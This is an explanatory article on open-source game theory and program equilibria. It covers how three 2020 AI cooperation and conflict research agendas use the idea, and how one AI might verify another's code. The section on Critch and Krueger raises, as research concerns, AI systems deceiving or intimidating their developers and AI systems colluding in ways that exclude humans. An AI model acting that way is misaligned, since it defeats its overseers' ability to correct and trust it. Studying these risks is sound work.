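# Open-source game theory in the cooperative AI and AI conflict research agendas

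## How reading each other's code can make a promise credible

Open-source game theory studies games in which players can read some or all of each other's decision procedures before they act. The players may be computer programs that read each other's source code, or institutions that read each other's bylaws. Such players can sometimes cooperate where standard game theory predicts they will not, even if they meet only once and no court, reputation or future business holds them to their promises. Three 2020 research agendas on cooperation and conflict between AI systems took up the idea because others can in principle inspect software in a way that nobody can inspect a human mind. One agenda was by Jesse Clifton, one by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, and one by Allan Dafoe and colleagues.

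### The commitment problem

The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, once and at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, uses these payoffs, with player 1's listed first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
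| **Player 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting scores one point more than cooperating. It gets 0 instead of −1 against a cooperator, and −2 instead of −3 against a defector. So both players defect and get −2 each, although they would have got −1 each if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player gains by changing only their own. Political scientists have long modelled arms races this way, with two states building up weapons although both would prefer mutual disarmament.

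Talking beforehand does not help. Even if both players promise to cooperate, the payoffs stay the same, so each still gains by defecting, whether or not they believe the other's promise. The promises therefore lack credibility, which Clifton defines as one agent's having reason to believe that another will do what it says it will do. A commitment device can make a promise credible. The term covers anything that binds an agent to a future action by removing its other options or attaching penalties to them.

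But a device that binds a player to cooperate unconditionally makes that player worse off. The other player defects and gets 0, while the committed player gets −3. The useful promise is a conditional commitment, "I cooperate if and only if you do." A player facing this commitment gets −1 by cooperating and −2 by defecting, and so cooperates.

If both players make this promise, they keep it whether both cooperate or both defect, so the promise alone doesn't determine which will happen. It also doesn't specify how each side checks the condition, or in what order. Programs can settle this, because a program has to specify exactly what it checks and what it does next.

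### Program games and the copy-checking program

In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the other's source code as input and picks an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that no player gains by replacing only their own program. The definition assumes that every program eventually halts and that the source code each player sees is the code that actually runs. The second assumption is a large one for real AI systems.

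Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, started from an observation of John von Neumann's about computers: a program is a list of instructions, but it is also a file, which other programs can read and compare. That is enough for the following program, which the literature calls CliqueBot:

```
if the other program's text is identical to mine:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

Two copies of this copy-checking program cooperate and get −1 each. If player 2 submits any other program, the texts differ, so player 1's program defects, and player 2 gets −2 by defecting or −3 by cooperating. Any replacement therefore earns at most −2, so neither player gains by switching. In the ordinary game a player can defect without affecting what the other does, but here a player cannot change what their program does without changing its text, which the other program responds to.

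Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows that a program can fairly easily check whether another program is a copy of itself without storing a full copy of itself. The program stores its own instructions once as data, and checks that the other program consists of those instructions followed by the same stored data. His appendix prints a version in BASIC. He also imagined a tournament of five such programs and five that always defect, each playing every other once, with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The copy-checkers finish with 13 points each and the defectors with 9.

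Howard noted that R. P. McAfee had independently reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. Tennenholtz's 2004 paper defined program equilibrium and proved a general theorem about it. In 2019 Andrew Critch proved a theorem in logic that lets programs with limited computing time cooperate by reasoning about each other's behaviour, without needing their text to match.

The main weakness of copy-checking is that the programs' text must match exactly. Adding one space to a line doesn't change how a program runs, but the altered program and the original will defect against each other. Howard saw that a population of such programs would split into types that cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else, "although the differences between types are minute". Two companies writing their programs separately would have to agree in advance on every character. Howard suggested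 comparing only the subroutine that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the programs could differ elsewhere, but the subroutines would still have to match exactly.

A second difficulty is that readable code can support too many agreements. Tennenholtz extended the copy-checking idea to any finite game. Each program plays its part of an agreed plan if all the programs match. If one player submits a different program, the others hold that player to the lowest payoff they can force. A program equilibrium can therefore deliver any payoffs that the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least this minimum. In Clifton's game the minimum is −2, so in one program equilibrium player 1 always cooperates while player 2 defects half the time, for average payoffs of −2 and −0.5. Player 1 does no better than under mutual defection but still cannot gain by submitting a different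 program.

Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If both players submit a program that ignores its input and defects, neither can improve on −2 by changing only their own. More generally, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, ETH Zürich, November 2026) proves that every equilibrium of the original game in which players do not randomise remains a program equilibrium. Readable code therefore adds cooperative equilibria without removing the bad one, so something else has to steer the players towards cooperation. In simulations where programs with higher payoffs spread through a population, every run with eight fully readable programs ended in full cooperation, as did 97.5% of runs in a ten-program version. This is encouraging, but the result depends on which programs are in the pool.

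### Programs that look for proofs

A program could avoid the problem of matching text by checking directly whether the other program will cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analyse one such program, DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It goes through every possible text up to a fixed length of *k* characters, checking whether each is a valid proof that the opponent will cooperate on reading DupocBot's code. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects if it doesn't.

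No opponent can exploit DupocBot by defecting while it cooperates, as long as the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. DupocBot cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent cooperates, so the opponent then does cooperate. If the opponent's code is too complicated for a short proof, DupocBot defects, even if the opponent would have cooperated.

DupocBot also cooperates with a copy of itself when *k* is large enough, though this is much less obvious. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does, and the other's action depends in turn on its own search. A proof therefore seems to have to show that there is a proof that there is a proof, and so on forever, which could not fit in *k* characters. If so, both searches would fail and both copies would defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and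 faculty, over several talks, what the two copies would do, and around 95% wrongly guessed that they would defect.

The explanation is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. If a proof system that can handle ordinary arithmetic can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some sentence S, then it can prove S itself. The system can therefore prove this conditional, harmless as it looks, only for sentences it can prove anyway. Critch's 2019 version adds length limits. Roughly, if the system can prove, for all large *k*, "if S has a proof of at most *k* characters, then S is true", then such a proof exists for all sufficiently large *k*.

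Now let S be "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". The conditional follows from the code, because if there is a proof of S within *k* characters, the search finds it and the program cooperates, which makes S true. The theorem then implies that a short enough proof of S exists, so both searches find it and both copies cooperate.

The regress never starts, because the proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Call it L: "if L has a proof, then both programs cooperate." Leaving out the accounting of lengths, the argument that Critch and colleagues outline goes like this:

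1. Suppose L has a proof. Then there is also a proof that L has a proof, and the two together yield a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. Both programs find that proof, so both cooperate.
3. Steps 1 and 2 establish that if L has a proof, both programs cooperate. That is L, so L now has a proof.
4. By steps 1 and 2 again, both programs cooperate.

This proof has finite length, so the search finds it once *k* is large enough. The pair is also a program equilibrium. Since nobody can exploit DupocBot, a player who switches to another program gets at best −1, the same payoff as before.

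The same reasoning works for some pairs of programs that are not identical. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates if it finds a proof of the weaker claim "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates", and show that it cooperates both with its own copy and with DupocBot. Programs can also cooperate without being certain that the other will. In a randomised variant, each program looks for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least *q*, and if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q* itself. Two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 80% when *q* is 0.9.

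Searching through all texts in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, so a program could try the relevant proof first and finish in a fraction of a second. This is true, but it brings back some of the advance coordination that proof search was meant to avoid. It is also not known how large *k* has to be, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists an explicit threshold among the open problems he offers to mathematicians. Simulation-based programs run the opponent's code instead of searching for proofs. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, describes one that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise copies what the opponent does against it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*,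 call this approach more practical than proof search.

### When the generous program defects

CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", is the mirror image of DupocBot. It searches for a proof that the opponent will defect, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. If proofs are limited to ten characters, it cooperates even against a program that always defects, because no proof of that defection is short enough. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. If the proof system is sound, CupodBot never defects against an opponent that cooperates. It therefore looks friendlier than DupocBot, and many readers of Critch and colleagues' work expected it to reach mutual cooperation more easily.

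Two CupodBots with a large limit defect against each other. The argument is the same as before, with the actions exchanged. If there is a short proof that CupodBot defects against its copy, the program finds it and defects. By Löb's theorem, it follows that such a proof exists, so neither program takes its default action of cooperating.

Critch and colleagues warn that two organisations may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection confidently, and that this cooperation can collapse if they open their books to each other. They suggest that an institution about to reveal its inner workings should first move from CupodBot-like policies to DupocBot-like ones, so that it cooperates on evidence of cooperation. The theorems are about programs that search for formal proofs, so they apply to committees and company cultures only by analogy. Still,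 the warning applies to any plan that relies on more transparency automatically improving cooperation.

The 2022 paper left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, but conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. A symmetry argument supports this conjecture but does not prove it. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code produces CupodBot, so the two should take opposite actions, and DupocBot cannot be the one that cooperates because nobody can exploit it. However, swapping the words in the programs does not swap them inside the proof system, where a proof that someone cooperates might be shorter than the corresponding proof that someone defects. One bot's search could then succeed within the limit while the other's failed.

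Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap by building a proof system that treats the two actions alike. Two symbols stand for the actions, and the axioms state only that one is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Swapping the symbols in a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length, so mirror-image searches succeed or fail together. The symmetry argument then works, and the conjecture holds in this system for every value of *k*: DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. With Clifton's payoffs, DupocBot gets 0 and CupodBot gets −3. Critch and colleagues did not specify a proof system, and this argument would not work in one that treats the two actions differently.

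The researchers wrote the whole theory in Lean, a language in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. The formalization includes a new proof that DupocBot cooperates with itself. For this, the team proved a bound on how much work it takes to verify proofs inside the system, where Critch and colleagues had assumed one.

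Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the 2022 paper. The paper describes a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent defects", and gives as an easy exercise that this program cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large *k* it defects against everyone. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. A proof of the statement would make the program defect, which would make "I cooperate" false and the statement true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists whatever the opponent does. The error supports Critch and colleagues' own argument that designers who cannot foresee how their programs will play can hardly be in equilibrium with one another.

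## What the three agendas of 2020 say about transparent AI systems

The programs in these theorems are a few lines long, and their designers wrote them to be read. The three research agendas of 2020 deal with advanced AI systems, which are far larger and harder to read. Clifton returns to readable code throughout his agenda, Critch and Krueger make it one of 29 research directions, and Dafoe and colleagues mention program equilibrium in one sentence.

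### Why rational parties fight

Clifton's agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, appeared in January 2020. It addresses failures of cooperation between actors who have transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. These failures include war, coercion, and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods. They could happen between agent-like AI systems or between humans who use powerful, narrow AI tools.

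He starts from a puzzle in the study of war. Fighting is costly, so both sides should prefer a settlement that gives each what it expects to get from fighting, without the cost. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why rational parties might fight anyway. They may be unable to commit to the terms of a settlement. They may have private information about their strength, and reasons to misrepresent it. Or they may be fighting over something they can't divide.

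Clifton largely sets aside indivisible stakes, using an argument by Robert Powell. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each. Country 1 would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost each side *c*. Their average payoffs from fighting are then *pd* − *c* and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c*. If both trust a simulator of the war, they can instead let one simulated war decide who gets the territory, which raises their average payoffs to *pd* and (1 − *p*)*d*. For example, if the territory is worth 100, country 1 has a 60% chance of winning, and war costs each side 20, the average payoffs are 40 and 20 from war but 60 and 40 from the simulated war.

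The simulated war helps only if the loser hands over the territory (commitment) and both sides accept the same *p* (information). Clifton concludes that problems of commitment and information are the most plausible of Fearon's explanations for war.

AI could affect both. Clifton expects it to change how well agents can make credible commitments, modify themselves or build successors, and model other agents. For instance, an AI system that can rewrite itself might make itself unable to break a treaty, and a system that can inspect the other side's software might check that the other side has done the same. But AI could also make credibility harder to achieve, because AI systems lack the signals that evolution gave humans, such as visible anger, which can make a threat to retaliate more believable. Clifton also asks whether AI systems that are becoming harder to interpret would hurry to make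 commitments while their overseers can still understand the systems well enough to believe those commitments.

Clifton uses program games to model how agents interact when they are transparent to each other. Because readable code allows more cooperative outcomes, agents may have an incentive to take part in such games, so he suggests that the games may help researchers understand interactions among advanced AI systems. He does not predict that these systems will exchange their source code. He calls open-source game theory an "idealized form of mutual auditing" and suggests learning from real auditing schemes, such as the Treaty on Open Skies, whose members let each other fly over their territory to monitor military activity. The comparison also shows how idealized the model is, since a flight can reveal where a state keeps its tanks but not how it will decide to use them.

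Clifton described the field as in its infancy. Most of the work covered two players who meet once. He asked how to construct cooperative programs automatically in more general settings, including those with more players and repeated play. He also asked when agents would have reason to enter open-source interactions, and how they could still benefit if each saw only part of the other's code or could not confirm that the code controlled the other's actions.

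Even with complete access to another agent's code, an agent may be unsure what that code will do, a difficulty Clifton raises in his section on rational agency. A program's output is a logical fact, and an agent with limited computing time can't work out every logical fact that matters to it. One theory describes how to assign probabilities to logical statements not yet proved or refuted, but Clifton notes that it has flaws when agents use it to make decisions.

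### Learning agents that see each other's parameters

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters learned in training. Reading a network's code without these parameters reveals little about how it will behave. Clifton therefore also considers learning agents, and sketches a general scheme by which two of them might cooperate.

The agents, or the people overseeing them, first agree on a welfare function. This is a formula that scores any pair of policies by how well both agents do, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions from observations. The formula might add up the two agents' payoffs, or multiply their gains over what each would get without an agreement. Each agent then follows its part of the highest-scoring pair, watches for signs that the other has deviated, and switches to a punishing policy if it detects any. How well this works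 depends on what the agents can see. Clifton compares four existing methods on this point:

| Method | What the agents can see | How an agent uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist conditional cooperation | The reward function and part of the state of the game | Takes low rewards as a sign that the other is defecting |
| Trained defection detector | The reward function and the full state | Estimates the probability that the other is cooperating |
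| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | The reward function, the full state and the other's actions | Checks each action against the cooperative policy |
| Learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA) | The history of observations and the other's policy parameters | Predicts how the other will learn |

Apart from LOLA, these methods judge the other agent by what happens in the game. LOLA needs a look inside it. An ordinary learning agent adjusts its parameters to raise its own payoff and treats the other agent as fixed. A LOLA agent takes into account that the other is learning too. Call the two agents' parameters θ₁ and θ₂, and their expected payoffs V₁ and V₂. Agent 1 predicts that agent 2 will take a small step in whatever direction raises V₂ fastest:

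Δθ₂ = η ∇V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ₂, and η sets the size of the step. Agent 1 then adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its own payoff after agent 2 has learned. This can lead agent 1 to reward cooperation and punish defection, because doing so changes what agent 2 learns. To calculate the step exactly, agent 1 must know θ₂.

Transparency serves a different purpose in LOLA than in a program game. A submitted program is fixed, so a player who reads it can learn what it will do. A LOLA agent reads the other agent's parameters, which are about to change, to predict and influence that agent, and neither agent has made a commitment.

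Clifton had also drafted a framework for "open-source learning" in 2019, in which agents see each other's source code and parameters. Like LOLA, it assumes that agents can efficiently verify what they see. His open questions include how they could do so and how much they could gain from partial verification. Because total transparency is hard to achieve, he expects real auditing schemes to need a mix of methods. He also asks how agents of unequal ability should deal with each other, for example when one learns only from its rewards and the other has an accurate model of the world.

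### When developers read the AI system

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, ask how technical research could reduce the risk that AI leads to human extinction. They sort their research directions by the number of human stakeholders and AI systems involved, and by whether the aim is for humans to understand the systems, instruct them or control them. Direction 12, "Generative models of open-source equilibria", is in the category where one human stakeholder controls one AI system. That category also includes research on shutting systems down safely and getting them to accept correction.

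Critch and Krueger point out that a computer can record every internal state of an AI system as it runs. Humans can therefore inspect the whole system in principle, although how much they understand will depend on progress in interpretability. Critch and Krueger compare this to Alice reading Bob's body language so well that she notices when he starts planning to deceive her. Bob then has a reason to change how he thinks as well as how he acts, because forming the plan reveals it. Classical game theory does not account for this because it assumes that players' thoughts are private.

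Critch and Krueger mainly ask whether a powerful AI system could learn to deceive its own developers. If it could, the developers might deploy it without recognising that its goals were wrong or that humans could not stop it. If it could not, Critch and Krueger would like a definite explanation of why. They also ask whether a powerful system could, merely by existing, intimidate or corrupt its creators into modifying or deploying it in ways that harm the public. They suggest that a diffuse version of this may already be happening with social media, where developers have a constant incentive to release updates that increase engagement, even if users are no better off.

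They recommend starting with one human and one relatively transparent AI system, and asking what long-run behaviour is possible. They don't model this case, and neither do program games. In a program game, the players read each other's programs on equal terms, and neither can alter the other's. Developers can rewrite an AI system, or run it in simulations before deploying it, while the system has no comparable access to them. The proof that two copies of DupocBot cooperate therefore helps little in judging whether a system could hide a plan from the people who built it.

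Critch and Krueger put interactions between AI systems second. They point out that an AI system that oversees others might have access to their source code. They cite Tennenholtz's and Critch's results on program equilibria, but leave open whether advanced AI systems would reach such equilibria, cooperative or not, and how the systems' design would affect this. They also cite Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, who argued in 2013 that "translucency" is a more realistic assumption than opacity for human institutions and for people who can read each other's body language. Critch and Krueger worry that, as a side effect, AI systems might learn to coordinate with each other in ways that exclude humans.

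### Commitment without readable code

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) set out to define a new research field. Most of them worked at DeepMind, and they wrote the paper for a December workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. They define cooperative AI as AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It addresses the "horizontal" problem of cooperation between several parties whose preferences all count, which they distinguish from the "vertical" problem of getting an AI system to serve the human it works for. Most of Clifton's agenda is horizontal in this sense, while Critch and Krueger's question about deceiving developers is vertical.

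"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" organises the field around four capabilities and illustrates each with self-driving cars. Understanding means being able to predict what others will do, including by knowing what they believe and want. A car should be able to tell whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it. Communication would let the car warn those behind it about debris on the road. Commitment matters when a car needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic, because another driver may make space only if the car is certain to continue across rather than settle in that lane. Institutions are the rules and norms that shape everyone's behaviour, such as a well-designed congestion charge.

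Program equilibrium appears in the section on understanding. To sustain cooperation, agents need to know enough about each other's strategies to expect to benefit from cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues add that some "more radically cooperative solution concepts" require even greater mutual understanding, and name program equilibrium and superrationality. Superrationality is Douglas Hofstadter's idea that equally rational players in the same position should expect to make the same choice, and so should cooperate. The paper doesn't explain how program equilibrium works, list any research questions about it, or use the term "open-source game theory". It cites Tennenholtz's article again in the section on commitment, as an example of research on delegation and mediation.

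This is a little surprising, because the commitment section is about the problem that program games address. Like Clifton, Dafoe and colleagues draw on Fearon and Powell for the view that rational agents fail to cooperate because of information problems or commitment problems. They classify commitments as unilateral if one agent can make them alone, and multilateral if several have to consent. They also distinguish unconditional commitments from conditional ones, which may depend on an event or on another agent's action.

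An agent can make a unilateral, unconditional commitment just by taking a step that is hard to reverse, as when a large firm adopts a technical standard before its competitors do. A unilateral conditional commitment can achieve more, since it is enough to solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. Dafoe and colleagues think such commitments are harder to construct, probably because the agent must commit to a more complex pattern of behaviour.

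Several unilateral promises can also together form a multilateral commitment. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, US states promise to give their electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins the national popular vote, provided that enough other states do the same. This works much like a copy-checking program, with published laws in place of source code.

Dafoe and colleagues discuss reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware as ways to make commitments. A good reputation makes an agent's promises more credible, because the agent would lose that reputation by breaking them. Agents can also hand a decision to a trusted third party, or sign contracts that an authority enforces. Smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, and tamper-resistant hardware may make some commitments possible without a central authority. None of these methods requires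 the parties to disclose how they make decisions, so most of this research programme would still apply even if AI systems never became transparent to one another.

The agendas thus differ in whose transparency they are concerned with:

| Agenda | Who is transparent to whom | What for | What they fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clifton | AI systems to each other | Credible agreements that prevent conflict | More effective threats, and races to commit first |
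| Critch and Krueger | An AI system to its developers, and secondarily AI systems to each other | Finding out whether an AI system could deceive its developers | AI systems that coordinate without humans |
| Dafoe and colleagues | Agents in general to each other, with code a marginal case | Improving the joint welfare of people and machines | Exclusion, collusion and coercion |

### Later work

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) cites all three agendas and proposes a research programme based on game theory. It argues that aligning each AI system with human goals separately is not enough. In its example, two AI agents each provide part of a service and choose a quality level from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part, and humans care only about this overall quality. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a small bonus: 4 points for the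 agent with the lower level, or 2 points each if they tie. If both choose 7, both get 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. From any tie above 0, either agent gains by going one level lower, so in the only equilibrium both choose 0 and get 2.

They devote a section to how AI systems could escape such traps by reading each other's code. Imagine two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Both value a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units, but each values a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3 and doesn't care about the other's town. If both clean their own streets, they get 30,000 units each, and if both fight global warming, they get 40,000 each. A fund that cleans its streets while the other fights global warming gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose AI systems manage the funds, and their code is public because donors demand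 transparency or because the funds want outsiders to find bugs. This suggests one answer to Clifton's question of why agents would enter open-source interactions, which is that their code may already be open for other reasons.

Conitzer and Oesterheld also point out that program equilibrium describes the choice facing the people who submit the programs, so it doesn't address how an AI system should itself learn or reason when it meets another that can read it. They write that a learning system would ideally discover a cooperative program on its own, but in the experiments they cite, agents using standard learning algorithms learn to defect against each other in both repeated games and program games. LOLA belongs to a line of research that seeks learning methods with better results. For now, trained systems may not reach a cooperative program equilibrium even when one exists.

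Simulation can also leave an AI system unsure whether it is being simulated. In the trust game, player 1 can give $10 to player 2, who receives three times as much and can return any part of it. A selfish player 2 would keep the $30, so player 1, expecting this, gives nothing. But suppose both are AI systems and player 1 can simulate player 2 before deciding. When player 2 finds itself holding $30, it may be in the simulation, where returning $15 could persuade player 1 to hand over real money. Whether it should return money depends on how likely it is to be the simulated copy, and philosophers disagree about how to calculate such probabilities.

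The Center on Long-Term Risk, the organisation behind Clifton's agenda, has since narrowed its focus. Its *Research* page lists two agendas that cover most of its current work. One is about model personas, the characters that language models take on, and how training shapes them. The other is about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to agents' bargaining strategies that make every party better off, whatever the original strategies were. The Center considers the 2020 agenda still influential, especially on its work on safe Pareto improvements.

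Safe Pareto improvements generalise surrogate goals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it the following year. Clifton illustrates it with a threat. If the target gives in, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Now the target appoints a representative that acts as if it valued something the target doesn't care about. If the representative refuses and the threatener carries out a threat against this surrogate goal, the threatener loses 1.9 instead of 2, so it prefers to threaten the surrogate goal. The representative gives in as often as the target would have, so the threatener is no worse off. If the threatener carries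 out the threat, the target loses nothing it cares about.

The scheme fails if the threatener doesn't believe that the representative will act on its surrogate goal, so it still needs a credible commitment. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study safe Pareto improvements in program games. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, argues that these improvements can make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power or requiring the parties to agree on what is fair. He warns that AI systems or the humans overseeing them might still rule out such improvements by locking in incompatible commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) attributes slow progress on this agenda to "very limited capacity" and announces a four-week online course to bring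 more people into the field.

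## Whether one AI can verify what another will do

The theorems about program games assume that players can rely on what they read in each other's programs. For real AI systems, this requires that the displayed code is the code that runs and controls the action, that the reader can work out what the code will do, and that nobody replaces it before it acts. A promise written in code is no more credible than a spoken one if any of these conditions fails.

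### Whether the disclosed code controls the action

Clifton imagines two robots playing a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each discloses its program, and both move by pressing a button at the same moment. If both disclose the copy-checking program, the texts match and both programs output "cooperate". But if robot 2's arm presses "defect" whatever its program outputs, robot 2 gets 0 and robot 1 gets −3. Clifton calls this possible mismatch between disclosed program and physical action a credibility gap. If each robot suspects the other of such a mismatch, they face the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma again.

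The 2020 agendas name three technologies that might help:

| Commitment device | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | A fixed, secret model produced this output from this input | Whether anyone acts on the output |
| Trusted hardware | A particular chip loaded this software | What the software will do, and whether the chip's maker is honest |
| Smart contract | A published program will carry out a transfer | Anything outside the system that runs the contract |

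A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove to another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To use one with a neural network, the owner first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the network's weights (its learned parameters). The commitment is a short string computed from the weights, and it would no longer match if the weights changed. With each answer, the owner supplies a proof that the committed weights produced it. *NanoZK* (2026) does this layer by layer, and the verifier checks the commitment against the model's announced identity. This check is needed because the proof shows only that some set of secret weights gives the output, as *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out. Clifton suggests that the target of a threat could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has a surrogate goal without revealing how it would respond to the threat.

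Such proofs are still slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that takes about 44 minutes per token (a word or part of a word) for a model with 7 billion parameters. It gives a proving time of about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model on another system, plus 23 days to generate the commitments. A game move could be a single token, but proofs would take far longer for a model that reasons at length before choosing. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework that can handle DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't rule the method out.

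Faster methods check less of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for a full zero-knowledge proof on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with a few milliseconds for its own scheme. The scheme commits the owner to a record of the whole computation, then reveals only the values along a path through the network. Its proofs are larger, at about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and disclose the weights on that path.

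Trusted hardware adds much less overhead. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a chip that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. When software loads, the chip measures it and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, so a remote party can check what is running. Engineers call this remote attestation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown below 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation also encrypts the links between graphics processors, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), so attestation can now cover a model spread over several of them. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still named the restriction to a single processor as the main limit.

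The remaining weaknesses mostly concern trust. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the evidence is only as reliable as the vendor's attestation infrastructure and the reader's list of approved software. Attackers may also extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use or timing, and if someone breaks the cryptography built into the chip, the owner has to replace the hardware. Two companies might accept these risks, but a state would have more reason to hesitate if its rival made the chips.

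Neither proofs nor attestation can verify that a robot's arm does what its program outputs. A smart contract closes this gap for a narrow class of actions, because the program itself holds and transfers the assets, so its output is the action. But the contract cannot verify that the information it receives from outside is true.

Smart contracts already handle large sums, so they show how commitment devices fare when people have strong reasons to cheat. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) draw on this record in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*. Several of them work at Flashbots and the Ethereum Foundation, which develop blockchain technology. They explain that the intermediary who orders transactions on a blockchain can see what others intend to do, simulate the results, and insert its own transaction just before or after theirs to profit at their expense. Agents that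 make their strategies readable to each other may therefore also expose those strategies to an intermediary.

Sun and colleagues also consider learning methods such as LOLA, which need proof that an opponent runs the parameters it reports. Companies may want to keep their parameters secret and ask a mediator to vouch for them. The mediator could then take a bribe to misreport the parameters at little risk, because no single agent could prove the deception.

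Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways of making a commitment hold. One is to prove cryptographically that each step followed the rules. In 2023 this made a neural network run 10 to 20 times slower on an ordinary processor, and it worked only for models up to about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The other is to let commitments run, watch for breaches and punish them. Most deployed systems did this, but it works badly when a single breach can earn more than the penalty. Sun and colleagues cite an exploit that caused a $20 million loss. They still propose using such commitment devices to test whether AI agents can cooperate when real money is at stake.

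### Whether the reader can predict what the code will do

A reader with a full copy of a neural network's weights, and perfect proof that the network controls the action, still has only billions of numbers. Nothing in them resembles the line "if the other program's text is identical to mine". *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) makes a related point about attestation, that knowing an agent runs on verified hardware is not enough to govern it.

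Clifton cites a similar argument made in 2016 by Joshua Kroll and colleagues about accountability for automated decisions. They argue that disclosing source code is often unnecessary for showing that a process is fair, because other techniques, including zero-knowledge proofs, can establish the relevant facts while the code stays secret. Disclosure is also often insufficient, because code is hard to analyse. They were writing about fairness to the people affected by such decisions, but the argument also applies to bargaining, where a party needs to know only whether the other side's program will keep the agreement.

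An AI that can read another's code may still lack the computing time to work out what that code will do, as Clifton warned. It could run the code instead of analysing it, but the code's behaviour in one situation may not show how it will behave in another. If each program runs the other to choose its move, the simulations can also continue forever.

Programs that read other programs' code have proved hard to write. In a 2013 tournament open to programs of any kind, each program received its opponents' source code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that attempts at analysis failed so badly that the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Neural networks face an additional obstacle, described in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022). If two networks are to read each other's weights, at least one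 must take in an input at least as large as itself, but successful networks are usually far larger than their inputs. Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no project that had trained general-purpose networks to play under full transparency.

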